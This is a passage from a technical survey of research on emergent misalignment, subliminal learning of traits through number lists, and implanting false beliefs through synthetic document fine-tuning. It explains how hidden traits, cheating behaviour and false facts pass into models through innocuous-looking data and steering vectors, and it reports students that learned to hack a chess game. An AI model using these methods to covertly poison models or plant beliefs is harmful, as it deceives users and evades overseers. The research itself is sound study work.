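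Soligo and colleagues also found separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment. Rank-1 adapters make this easier to study because each one adds only a multiple of one fixed vector, and one can see which texts make that multiple large. Within one broadly misaligned model, different adapters appeared to specialise in different kinds of misalignment. So a model can have a general direction for misalignment that is made up of several parts.

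Haseeb and Tahir looked for such parts among the attention heads, the units within a layer that fetch information from other tokens. For each of three fine-tuned models, they copied one head's output at a time into the base model and measured how far this moved the base model's state towards the misalignment direction at layer 23. Of the 368 heads in earlier layers, three were among the five with the largest effect for all three models. If each top five were drawn at random, the chance of even one head appearing in all three would be about one in a thousand.

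They then did the reverse during generation, replacing the outputs of each model's top five heads with the base model's. For comparison, they did the same with five random heads from the same layers. Each rate comes from 144 answers to nine questions.

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, unchanged | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
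| Five random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Replacing five heads removed roughly three quarters of the misalignment in the finance and sports models, but well under half in the medical one. The answers did not become less coherent. Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the three shared heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another, which restored 59% to 119% of the effect that the recipient's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers.

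Some agreement between the directions is unsurprising, though, because the three models had the same base and optimiser seed, and the directions came from the same 50 pairs of answers, all written by the medical model. The head replacement is stronger evidence than the overlap, since it changed what the models wrote.

### Why the general solution is easier to learn

A model could learn to give bad advice only about medicine. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared this narrow solution with the general one. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't produce the narrow solution, so they penalised the model's KL divergence from the base model on questions outside medicine. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty leaves the model free to change its medical answers but discourages other changes.

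The comparison covers efficiency (how far the loss falls for a change of a given size) and stability (how well the learned behaviour survives small disturbances to that change). According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the result, the general solution is much easier to reach by both measures.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a fine-tune pushes the model's state towards harmful advice by

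ac + bdm.

Here c is the strength of the signal all inputs share, and d is the strength of the signal that marks a text as medical. The variable m is 1 on medical text and 0 on text unrelated to medicine. Training adjusts the weights a and b, which both start at zero.

In a purely medical dataset m is always 1, so the loss depends only on the total push, ac + bd. Suppose it is lowest when the push equals 1. Infinitely many pairs of a and b achieve this. Gradient descent changes a and b in proportion to c and d, which leads to

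a = c/(c² + d²), b = d/(c² + d²).

With c = 3 and d = 1, the result is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. Medical text gets a push of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, and unrelated text still gets 0.9. To avoid pushing unrelated text, the model would need a = 0 and b = 1. The training loss would be the same, but the weight vector would be about 3.2 times as long (1 instead of √0.1 ≈ 0.316). This solution would also be less stable, because random noise proportional to that length would disturb the push on medical text about 3.2 times as much.

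The general solution is cheaper because it uses the strongest signal available, the part that all inputs share. If the medical signal were the stronger one, with c = 1 and d = 3, unrelated text would get only a tenth of the push. A KL penalty changes the outcome by adding examples with m = 0, where any push is costly, so a has to shrink and b has to grow. (Real networks have far more than two weights, of course, and the calculation simply assumes that a direction for harmful advice exists.)

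Zhang and colleagues searched for less misaligned solutions without a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice, varying the learning-rate schedule so that some runs might reach a different solution. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the one with the lower training loss also had the better alignment score. With more than 200 test questions, the largest difference in alignment score within such a pair was only about 2 to 5 points out of 100. Since the KL penalty can produce a narrow solution, this search shows only that ordinary training doesn't readily find one.

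The calculation also predicts that the push should weaken gradually as questions become less like the training data. Li and colleagues tested something close to this in 12 combinations of model and dataset, using 822 real user questions that a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured the distance between the base model's activation for each question and its average activation for the training questions. After fine-tuning, they scored the answers for "evilness". The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73, so questions nearer to the training data tended to get worse answers. For the base models' answers, there was almost no correlation (−0.07).

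They sorted the questions by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which smooths out much of the variation between individual questions. The correlation is therefore better evidence about kinds of question than about any one question. They show the layer with the best result, but the correlation held across many layers. *Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment Through the Lens of Data-Mediated Transfer* likewise finds that misalignment spreads more readily when the training and test prompts have a similar underlying structure, and when a prompt leaves room for a coherent harmful answer.

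Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in activation differences. They measured δ at the last token of each prompt, before the model wrote anything. Test prompts whose original activations overlapped more with those of the training prompts shifted in more similar ways. At layer 32, this overlap explained 84% of the variation in similarity, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions.

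### Personas that the model already had

A preference for efficient solutions explains why the change extends beyond medicine, but not why it leads to malice. Wang and colleagues looked for the answer in concepts that GPT-4o had before fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or latent, has a fixed vector and an activation strength that varies with the input. Their autoencoder had 2.1 million latents and was trained on activations from the model's middle layer as it processed pretraining text.

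They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to elicit misaligned answers, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000, keeping the strength low enough that at most 10% of the answers became incoherent, and kept the ten latents that caused the most misalignment.

The strongest of the ten was a "toxic persona" latent. It is most active in pretraining text on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chat data it activates on jailbreaks, especially those that get the model to play a role. Adding its vector made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The increase in its activation also separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones.

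Several of the other latents concern sarcasm, and one is most active on long passages of satirical bad advice. This suggests that the malice comes from the characters a model learns to imitate during pretraining, some of whom give terrible advice. Fine-tuning on bad medical advice can lower the loss by making such a character more active, which also brings out the character's other habits, such as recommending crime.

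In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found much the same in four open-weight models. Steering with single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models nearly back to their original misalignment rates. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a pretraining corpus for text that accounts for these latents, and found stories about villains and domination.

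The toxic persona latent is useful to auditors mainly because its activation rises before the misalignment score does. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in a dataset of 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice, or 75% of the code, was bad. With only 5% bad data, the latent's activation had already risen substantially, while the misalignment score was still zero. The activation also rose in a GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on programming tests, though that model's misalignment score was also zero.

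But Wang and colleagues already knew which questions would bring out the misbehaviour. They also ranked latents by their change on the fine-tuning data alone, and the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still came in the top 100, a short enough list to read by hand. An auditor with neither those questions nor the training data would have to hope that the same latents stand out on ordinary text.

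Fine-tuning on bad advice also weakens some latents. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, a follow-up from December 2025, examined the 1,000 latents whose activation fell the most. Many of these concern giving answers, explanations and practical advice. The latent that fell the most is most active at the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns, so it seems to be part of the model's usual assistant persona. Adding it back reduced misalignment to below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Many of the latents in this group could restore good behaviour when added back, but subtracting them from the original model did little harm.

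Wang and colleagues found that a little good data reverses the misalignment, as one might expect given how effective restoring the assistant persona is. In a model that insecure code had misaligned, training on 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and the same amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) warns that the speed of such a reversal can be misleading. Its experiments also showed almost immediate realignment at first, but differences in the length of the training answers largely explained this. After correcting for length, the researchers could misalign and realign the same models repeatedly.

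### Persona vectors and overlapping features

Training a sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute, and an auditor may want to check for a particular trait without one. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) start from a plain-language description of the trait. For evil, as Li and colleagues describe it, the method runs the model with some system prompts that tell it to be evil and others that tell it to be kind. The difference between the average activations is the persona vector. Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning causes broad shifts along such vectors, which they use to explain emergent misalignment.

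Because the persona vector comes from prompts, an auditor can compute it on the base model without a misaligned model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes using the vector to monitor how far a model has moved towards a trait, and subtracting it to suppress the trait. Both uses require someone to name the trait first, so a persona vector for evil doesn't help with a model whose unusual property is a false belief about ovens.

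Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, explain the spread without a character, by the interference between overlapping directions that the superposition hypothesis predicts. Suppose training strengthens a feature with direction u by an amount α. The measured strength of another feature, with direction w, then changes by

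α(u·w).

If a model's directions for bad medical advice and other harmful content have a cosine similarity of 0.3, moving 10 units along the first also moves the model 3 units along the second, even though no training example contains that other content. Zhang and colleagues describe the evidence as a similarity between the training data and a harmful direction, which pushes the model's answers in that direction.

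This account fits easily with the persona account. Features may overlap because the same characters display them in pretraining text, and a persona may just be a group of features that lie close together. The geometry also offers a way to estimate, before fine-tuning, which behaviours will change along with the one in the training data.

Li and colleagues argue that fine-tuning doesn't simply switch the model to a general evil persona, because such a persona's misbehaviour shouldn't depend on how close a question is to the training data. They compared four models trained on insecure code with the same base models under an evil system prompt. The average correlation between distance from the training data and evilness was −0.75 after fine-tuning and only −0.08 with the prompt.

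That second average combines very different results across models. For Olmo 3.1, the correlation with the evil prompt was −0.66, slightly stronger than the −0.65 after fine-tuning. For Gemma 3, it was +0.69. So evil prompts don't reliably produce either the fine-tuning pattern or a flat one. The results count against a complete switch of character, but they are compatible with a persona that becomes more active on some questions than on others, which is how a latent normally works.

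### One shared direction, or several?

Most evidence for a shared direction comes from datasets of bad advice, which are similar in format as well as harmfulness. Li and colleagues extracted mean-difference directions from models trained on a wider range of data. They included a dataset of unpopular tastes, in which the model says it likes things such as out-of-tune recorder solos, and they rewrote some of the advice as code while keeping its content. The table gives cosine similarities averaged over layers.

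| Base model | Training datasets compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 |

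The direction learned from medical advice is more similar to the one learned from a fondness for bad recorder music than to the one learned from the same medical advice written as code. Format therefore accounts for much of the agreement between directions. Format also affects behaviour. Changing a dataset from advice to code, or the reverse, lowered the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average.

Directions from different datasets are not always interchangeable, either. The Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction reduced this to 1.30%, but ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. Removing an irrelevant direction should have changed little, so the insecure-code direction may overlap with something that suppresses misalignment, such as the assistant features that OpenAI found, though Li and colleagues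 did not test this.

These results rule out a single mean-difference direction that works for every misaligned model, but the models could still share a component. A mean difference combines everything that distinguishes a model's misaligned answers from its aligned ones, so a large difference in format can hide a smaller one in persona. A sparse autoencoder can separate the two. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona latent was active in every misaligned model, including those trained on insecure code, though the full set of active latents differed between datasets. The code models had the most unusual set and were more likely to express a desire for control, whereas the advice models were more likely to give users harmful advice.

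*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour separately and compares each harmful dataset with a harmless one of the same form. It describes the cause of the broad generalisation as unresolved, partly because studies use such different models and training methods that nobody can test their explanations against one another.

The change inside a single model also spans many directions. Zhang and colleagues tried to reconstruct the activation differences on test prompts from the main directions of change on training prompts. At the last token of the prompt, the match improved steadily as they added directions, reaching a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with 128 directions, which is few for a model with thousands of dimensions. Steering with one direction can be enough to produce misaligned behaviour even when fine-tuning has changed much else in the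 model.

A model's position along the shared direction also doesn't reliably predict how it will answer. Li and colleagues added one or a few random tokens to the end of eight standard questions, which hardly changes their meaning. The evilness scores for variants of the same question had an average spread of 52 to 74 points out of 100, depending on the model. In the three models they analysed further, these scores had correlations of 0.69, 0.34 and −0.06 with the misalignment direction. A direction they fitted to predict the scores from the base model's activations did better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.75. So how badly a fine-tuned model answers a question depends partly on how the base model already represented the question.

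## Subliminal learning: how a preference travels through number lists

In subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in July 2025, a language model picks up a trait from training data that have no visible connection with it. They used a system prompt (a standing instruction that precedes every conversation) to tell one model, the teacher, to love owls, and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers that contained nothing but numbers, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on them. The student never saw the instruction about owls, but afterwards it named the owl as its favourite animal more often.

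Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment with cats on Qwen2.5 7B, using 10,000 number lists. They also had another model remove lists that might allude to cats, such as those containing the number 9 (for nine lives) or the sequence 99 97 116, which spells "cat" in ASCII. Before training, Qwen named the cat in 2.0% of its answers to 50 questions about favourite animals. After training, the average over six runs was 67.7%, but the runs varied a lot (95% confidence interval 49.0% to 86.4%).

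Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passes only between models with the same starting point. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) notes that number lists from GPT-4.1 did not make a Qwen model prefer owls. Blank and colleagues saw the same failure in both directions between Qwen and OLMo 3 7B, and even between Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, where changes in the cat rate ranged from −3.7 to +0.7 percentage points. The number lists are therefore unlikely to contain a coded message about cats, since a different model should be able to learn from that too.

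With much more data, a preference can transfer weakly between model families. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen students on the same million lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher, using several LoRA settings. Llama named the cat in none of 1,000 answers before training and in a few percent of answers afterwards. The Qwen students named it in 57% to 80% of answers after training, depending on the setting.

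### Why imitation pulls a student towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains why a shared starting point matters. Let both models begin with the same weights, and let the teacher take one small gradient step that strengthens some trait, changing its weights by t. On any input, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about Jt, where J is the matrix that converts a small change in weights into a change in outputs. If the student takes a gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

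s = ηJᵀJt,

where η is the learning rate. The overlap between the two changes is then

s·t = η‖Jt‖² ≥ 0.

The student therefore moves partly in the teacher's direction, or at worst at right angles to it, whatever the input is about. Moving along t strengthens the trait, so a small step with a positive component along t strengthens it in the student too.

The derivation requires J to be the same for both models, which *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) traces to their shared initial weights. It also assumes that both steps are small and that the student imitates the teacher's outputs directly. It gives no minimum size for the effect. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the derivation covers only the student's first update and doesn't guarantee that later updates stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the initial weights. The derivation also doesn't strictly cover the owl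 experiment, because a system prompt leaves the teacher's weights unchanged. It more closely fits a variant in which Cloud and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher to have the preference, and the preference also transferred there.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested subliminal learning over many training steps. They used a small network from the original study that classifies handwritten digits and has three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and learned only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. It then classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

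The imitation gradient and the digit-recognition gradient were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but the overlap was positive on 78% of steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part whenever the overlap was positive, digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10%, although the student learned the spare outputs just as well. In this network, the small but persistent overlap evidently accounts for the transfer.

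### Which numbers carry the signal?

One explanation is interference in the output matrix, which has far more rows (one per token) than the model's state has dimensions. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, Zur, Loftus and colleagues propose that "owl" and a number such as "087" become entangled, so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. A teacher model that prefers owls would then write 087 slightly more often, and a student that learns to do the same would also become more likely to say "owl".

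Zur and colleagues tested this without any fine-tuning. They told Qwen2.5 7B in its system prompt to love the number 23, and its preference for cats rose from 1% to 90%. Such prompts worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for fine-tuning on number lists. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared unusually often in the lists from the teacher that loved that animal. But when they stopped a GPT-4.1 nano teacher from writing tokens with a probability below 5%, the success rate for owls was still about 28%, down from 60%. Rare tokens therefore carry some of the signal but probably not all of it.

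The most direct evidence against this account comes from Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues. According to Blank and colleagues, they trained students only on tokens that were not entangled with the animal, and the preference still transferred. Schrodi and colleagues instead trace the signal to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different preferences would write different numbers. At most positions the preceding text largely determines the next token, but at a few, several tokens are about equally likely and a slight bias can decide between them. Leaving these positions out of the training loss eliminated the effect, according to Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*.

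Divergence tokens show where the signal is in the data, but not how learning to write one number instead of another changes a model's answers about cats.

### The teacher's vector and the student's

Blank and colleagues propose that the teacher's system prompt acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns to steer itself in the same way. They define two vectors, each an average over number-list prompts x:

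v_teacher = average of [h_base(trait prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)]

v_student = average of [h_student(neutral prompt, x) − h_base(neutral prompt, x)]

Here h is the residual stream at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The teacher's vector is the difference in h between two system prompts given to the same model. The student's vector is the average change in h from fine-tuning, measured between two models given the same prompt.

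Over the first 1,000 training steps, Blank and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between v_teacher and the student's shift, averaged over all layers. It rose steadily for every trait but stayed at about 0.1 for control students, trained on lists from a teacher with a neutral prompt. Since both vectors come from number prompts, they might resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the trait, so the researchers subtracted what the vectors for different traits had in common. Teacher and student vectors for the same trait remained similar, while those for different traits typically had a similarity near zero.

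Adding v_student to the base model made it express the trait far more often, without any fine-tuning. Replacing the student's component along v_student with the base model's value removed over half of the trait-related behaviour.

In similar tests on the cat-loving teacher, removing v_teacher while the model wrote its lists meant that students learned almost none of the preference from them. Steering the base model with v_teacher, without mentioning cats in its prompt, produced lists that transmitted the preference.

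The evidence for a single vector is good but incomplete. Blank and colleagues say that adding v_student to Qwen doesn't fully reproduce the preference, and removing the vector doesn't fully eliminate the preference. They also chose layers and steering strengths separately for different tests. In the Qwen test, they took v_student from layer 10 but added it at every layer, so the vector had many chances to affect the output.

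"Preference" may also be too specific a word for what the vector carries. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained some students on numbers from teachers that hated cats. These students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and much more often than the original model (8%). But students of a crimson-loving teacher named crimson as their favourite colour 65% of the time, compared with only 3% for students of a crimson-hating teacher. So the attitude sometimes transfers along with the topic, but sometimes mostly does not.

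### Which traits transfer, and why even random vectors do

If the student learns the teacher's vector, a preference should transfer only when that vector can produce it. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often Qwen named the animal when they steered it with v_teacher, and how often a trained student named it. The two rates correlated at ρ = 0.752. Steering never made Qwen name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and none of those four preferences transferred. Steering worked well for peacocks, but that preference transferred only with ten passes through the data, not with two.

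However, Feng and colleagues later obtained strong transfer for rabbits and frogs in the same model by using rank-1 adapters and adjusting the learning rate. They did only one run per animal, but the results suggest that steerability predicts transfer under a particular training recipe, not whether a preference for an animal can transfer at all.

Blank and colleagues also replaced the system prompt with steering vectors of their own choice, including random ones. Within 1,000 steps, every student's internal shift had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with its teacher's vector. Vectors for happiness or pirate speech also changed how the students wrote. Vectors for baby talk and Gen-Z slang had only weak effects on the teacher, and the students learned these vectors without taking on the style. Training can therefore clearly shift a model internally without making its answers unusual. Blank and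 colleagues call the general process steering vector distillation, and subliminal learning is the case where the vector has a meaning.

A small calculation shows why the vector's meaning doesn't matter. Suppose the teacher is the base model with a small vector v added to its final state. This raises the logit of each token j by u_j = W_j·v, where W_j is again that token's row in the output matrix. From the gradient given earlier, the average component of the training push along v is

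Σ_j (q_j − p_j)u_j ≈ Var(u),

where p_j and q_j are the base model's and the teacher's probabilities, and the variance is over tokens weighted by p_j. A variance can't be negative, so the student moves towards v even if v is random.

The variance is close to zero where only one continuation is plausible. It is larger where several are plausible and v raises the probability of some relative to others, which fits the evidence about divergence tokens. Every number that v makes slightly more or less likely contributes to the signal, so removing a few entangled numbers may not remove it. A model with a different output matrix would have different u_j, so the same lists would change it in a different direction.

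The signal can be very weak at any one token. If two numbers are equally likely and v changes their logits by +0.1 and −0.1, the teacher writes the first about 55% of the time. The average push is 0.01, but each individual choice pushes by about 0.1 in one direction or the other. After 100 such choices, the push is only as large as its own sampling error, though 10,000 lists contain many more than that. (The calculation puts the vector at the output, whereas a real teacher's shift passes through many layers first.)

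### Why the optimiser matters

In Blank and colleagues' experiments, students acquired the trait when trained with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, but not with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD changes each weight in proportion to its gradient. A small fraction of the LoRA weights had far larger gradients than the others, so they dominated the updates and obscured the weak signal along v_teacher. Adam divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, which lets all the weights move at similar rates.

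The best evidence for this explanation comes from a version of SGD with a fixed rate for each weight. Blank and colleagues took the rates from an Adam run, froze the 10% of weights that Adam had slowed the most, and gave all the others the same rate. Subliminal learning occurred with this setup. It still didn't occur with plain SGD when they adjusted the learning rate to reach about the same training loss as Adam, so lowering the loss wasn't enough on its own.

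But Adam isn't necessary. Feng and colleagues transferred the preference with plain SGD, using 100,000 different lists and a learning rate of 3, compared with 0.0002 for Adam. When they trained for the same number of steps on 10,000 lists repeated 30 times, SGD failed and Adam succeeded. Large gradients in a few weights are therefore a good explanation of why SGD needs more data, but they don't make transfer with SGD impossible.

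### Is it an artefact of low-rank training?

With full fine-tuning, Blank and colleagues found no transfer from system-prompted teachers in Qwen, Llama or OLMo. Steering vectors still passed from teacher to student, but less strongly and less consistently. The cosine similarity was above 0.3 for all traits, but the students' writing changed less often than with LoRA.

This conflicts less with the original demonstrations on language models than it might seem. As Nief and colleagues point out, Cloud and colleagues used rank-8 LoRA for their open-weight models and OpenAI's fine-tuning service for the GPT models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains them. The digit network is harder to reconcile, because full training with plain SGD works there. Blank and colleagues trained only that network's biases, the natural way for it to learn a constant shift, and the student's accuracy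 stayed close to 10%. The steering-vector account therefore doesn't seem to cover this case, though the gradient-step theorem offers an explanation.

Nief and colleagues called subliminal learning an artefact of LoRA. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks, weak at very low and very high ones, and absent with full fine-tuning. But they used the same learning rate for every rank. When Feng and colleagues adjusted the learning rate for each rank, the preference transferred best at the lowest ranks. With 25,800 lists, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, the preference transferred strongly at every rank they tried and with full fine-tuning.

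Their explanation is that a student with many adjustable weights can fit a small dataset by memorising individual lists. A rank-1 student has fewer weights to memorise with, so it has to learn something the lists share, such as the teacher's shift. Adding more lists makes memorising harder, but repeating the same ones doesn't. Consistent with this, the higher-rank students picked up less of the preference from 40 passes over 10,000 lists than from two passes over 25,800.

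Feng and colleagues also tested the explanation at a fixed rank. With 10,000 lists, a rank-128 student never named the cat. Adding a penalty on the size of its weights raised the rate to 78% and concentrated almost the whole update to each matrix in about one direction. The penalty that kept emergent misalignment narrow worked differently, by discouraging changes in the model's answers outside medicine. The penalty here only discourages large weights. In the earlier two-weight example, the general solution had smaller weights, so a penalty on size would favour it.

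Full fine-tuning spreads the change over many more directions, but the trait can still depend on a few of them. Feng and colleagues fully fine-tuned an owl student on a million lists, and each matrix's update had an effective rank of about 1,900. When they kept only the strongest eight directions in each matrix's update and scaled them up to the size of the original update, the student named the owl 86% of the time, the same as with the whole update. With one direction per matrix, it named the owl 52% of the time.

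Feng and colleagues report results at the learning rate that transferred each preference best, which partly accounts for these transfer rates. When they chose the learning rate at which the model best predicted new number lists, preferences for cats and dolphins still transferred more strongly at low rank, but preferences for owls and dogs transferred little at any rank. A developer who tunes training in the ordinary way may therefore see much less transfer.

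### Where the shift appears in the student

The student's vector can act on images as well as text. Amjith and colleagues trained only the language part of a model that reads both, then measured the average shift in its representations at text tokens. When they added this constant vector to every token of the base model, its representations of unrelated images moved 2.11 times as far towards the trait as the student's had. They attribute the excess partly to the student's shift being larger on text than on images.

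Yet the preference can depend heavily on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues trained a Qwen student on number lists from a teacher model that had a preference for wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. The student's answers contained "wolf" 97.9% of the time under that prompt, but only 0.9% of the time under Qwen's usual prompt.

They then switched the LoRA adapter on and off at individual tokens in students trained with Qwen's usual prompt. Turning it on only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt recovered most of the effect for cats and eagles, while turning it on everywhere else produced very little. Early feed-forward networks apparently add the signal at that word, and attention carries it to the answer. The shift can therefore affect answers to any question while still depending on a few tokens that were in every training example.

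To find which layers the shift affects, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026), in *Subliminal Steering*, steered teachers with a known vector instead of a system prompt. They trained the vector to make the model produce a target such as "owl" or "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", then added it to a chosen range of layers while the teacher wrote numbers. The students' shift aligned best with the vector at roughly the layers where they had steered the teacher. Starting the range at a later layer moved the peak in alignment later too. Subtracting the vector from the teacher generally shifted the student in the opposite direction. The number lists evidently preserve the vector's sign and, roughly, its position in the network.

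Steered teachers also transmitted preferences to Llama and Phi students that system-prompted teachers had failed to influence. Transfer also worked with full fine-tuning on only 10,000 lists. Morgulis and Hewitt recovered the vector from the lists by freezing the base model and training a single new vector to predict the numbers. The same method failed in preliminary tests on lists from system-prompted teachers. A system prompt may be similar enough to a steering vector to transmit a preference, but not equivalent to a single vector that acts identically across a range of layers.

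### Skills that a single vector captures poorly

Dubiński and colleagues asked whether subliminal learning could transfer skills as well as simple traits like loving owls, and whether one vector could account for those skills. One teacher learned to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, and another learned to count letters. The students trained on unrelated text from these teachers, and the results were strongest with LoRA adapters on the attention layers only. For comparison, the researchers trained a steering vector directly on each task. The table gives accuracy for the counting task and R², the share of variation that the predictions explain, for the network task.

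| | Network: familiar inputs | Network: inputs shifted by 0.5 | Counts from 0 to 10 | Counts from 11 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subliminal student | 0.38 | 0.29 | 59.8% | 11.1% |
| Trained steering vector | 0.39 | 0.11 | 48.8% | 0.0% |

Without training, the model counted 27.3% of the smaller numbers correctly and almost never gave a valid answer to the network task. The vector matched the student on familiar network inputs but generalised much less well, even though it was trained on the task itself and the student was not. The student must have learned something that this vector couldn't reproduce. But the vector acted in only one layer and only at the last token of the prompt, and one that acted in more places might have done better.

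Conditional behaviour is less of a problem for the account. Dubiński and colleagues used a steering vector to make a teacher answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on 4.5 million of the teacher's number lists answered in French on up to 17% of such prompts, and never when the name was a man's or there was no name. In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking. Students trained on its number lists tried to hack in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the base model.

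## False facts implanted by synthetic documents

A false fact such as the 450°F oven applies only in certain contexts, unlike a preference for cats. Researchers usually implant one through synthetic document fine-tuning, which Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) developed into a general procedure at Anthropic and described in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. Researchers use the method to build model organisms, and have proposed using it to overwrite dangerous knowledge with errors.

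### Writing the documents

The procedure starts with a "universe context", a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim is true. In the cake case, professional bakers heat the oven to 450°F instead of 350°F and put frozen butter in the batter. The detail helps because a false claim has consequences for other facts. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for instance, a model would need to be told whether the year was still the same length.

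The researchers then extract a list of key facts. For each fact, a language model lists kinds of document that might mention it, such as textbooks and news articles. It plans specific documents of each kind, writes them, then criticises and rewrites them. Wang and colleagues first reported that this last step greatly strengthened the belief. In June 2025 they added a correction. Because of a bug, the model that wrote the first drafts had not been given the universe context, so the drafts sometimes contradicted it. With the bug fixed, rewriting helped only modestly.

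Researchers train the model on the documents as extra pretraining text. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 documents per fact. Each set of documents contained about 20 million tokens and cost roughly $80 to generate. They used rank-64 LoRA adapters and mixed in an equal number of ordinary web pages.

Two of their other false facts recur in studies of activation differences. In August 2022, 59% of Kansas voters rejected an amendment to remove abortion protections from the state constitution, but in the synthetic documents it passes by 52% to 48%. Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, received a controversial approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and later left the market. In the documents, its trial results are strong and the approval is unanimous.

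Variety among the documents is important. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and changed how many different prompts produced them. Models trained only on paraphrases of the universe context did about as well on direct questions as models trained on more varied documents, but much worse when they had to apply the fact somewhere else.

### Testing for belief

*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* partially replicates the work by Wang and colleagues. It argues that measurement is the core problem, because language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp beliefs that one could look up. Wang and colleagues define belief loosely, as behaving consistently with a claim in a wide range of contexts, so the tests differ mainly in context.

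| Test | What it could look like for the cake fact |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Choose between 350°F and 450°F |
| Open question | Explain how to bake a cake |
| Comparison | Read descriptions of both worlds and decide which is real |
| Practical task | Write the code for a smart oven |
| Indirect consequence | Describe safety rules for a commercial bakery kitchen |
| Rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment |
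| Debate | Defend the answer over four turns against another model |

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one per model, and had Claude 4 Sonnet judge whether each answer fitted the false version or the true one. Most of the trained models used the false fact in practical tasks, although the documents looked nothing like these tasks. The false facts also affected answers to fairly remote questions. For example, a model taught the inverse cube law gave different estimates of the chance of finding planets around other stars.

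Most of the beliefs also survived pressure. When an opponent objected that such a narrow vote in Kansas was unlikely to have changed the law immediately, the trained model defended the story by citing high turnout in conservative rural counties. A model given the false story only in its system prompt eventually conceded that it was problematic. Warning the trained models that they had just learned something false and telling them to answer from first principles lowered belief only slightly.

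More reasoning didn't help much either. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3 32B, a reasoning model, and let it reason for up to 1,200 tokens. It switched between the false claim and the true one in at most about 10% of its reasoning traces. In one trace, it wrote that 350°F is common advice but still settled on 450°F. This may reflect current reasoning training more than the belief itself, since, as the researchers point out, developers have had little reason to train models to question their existing beliefs.

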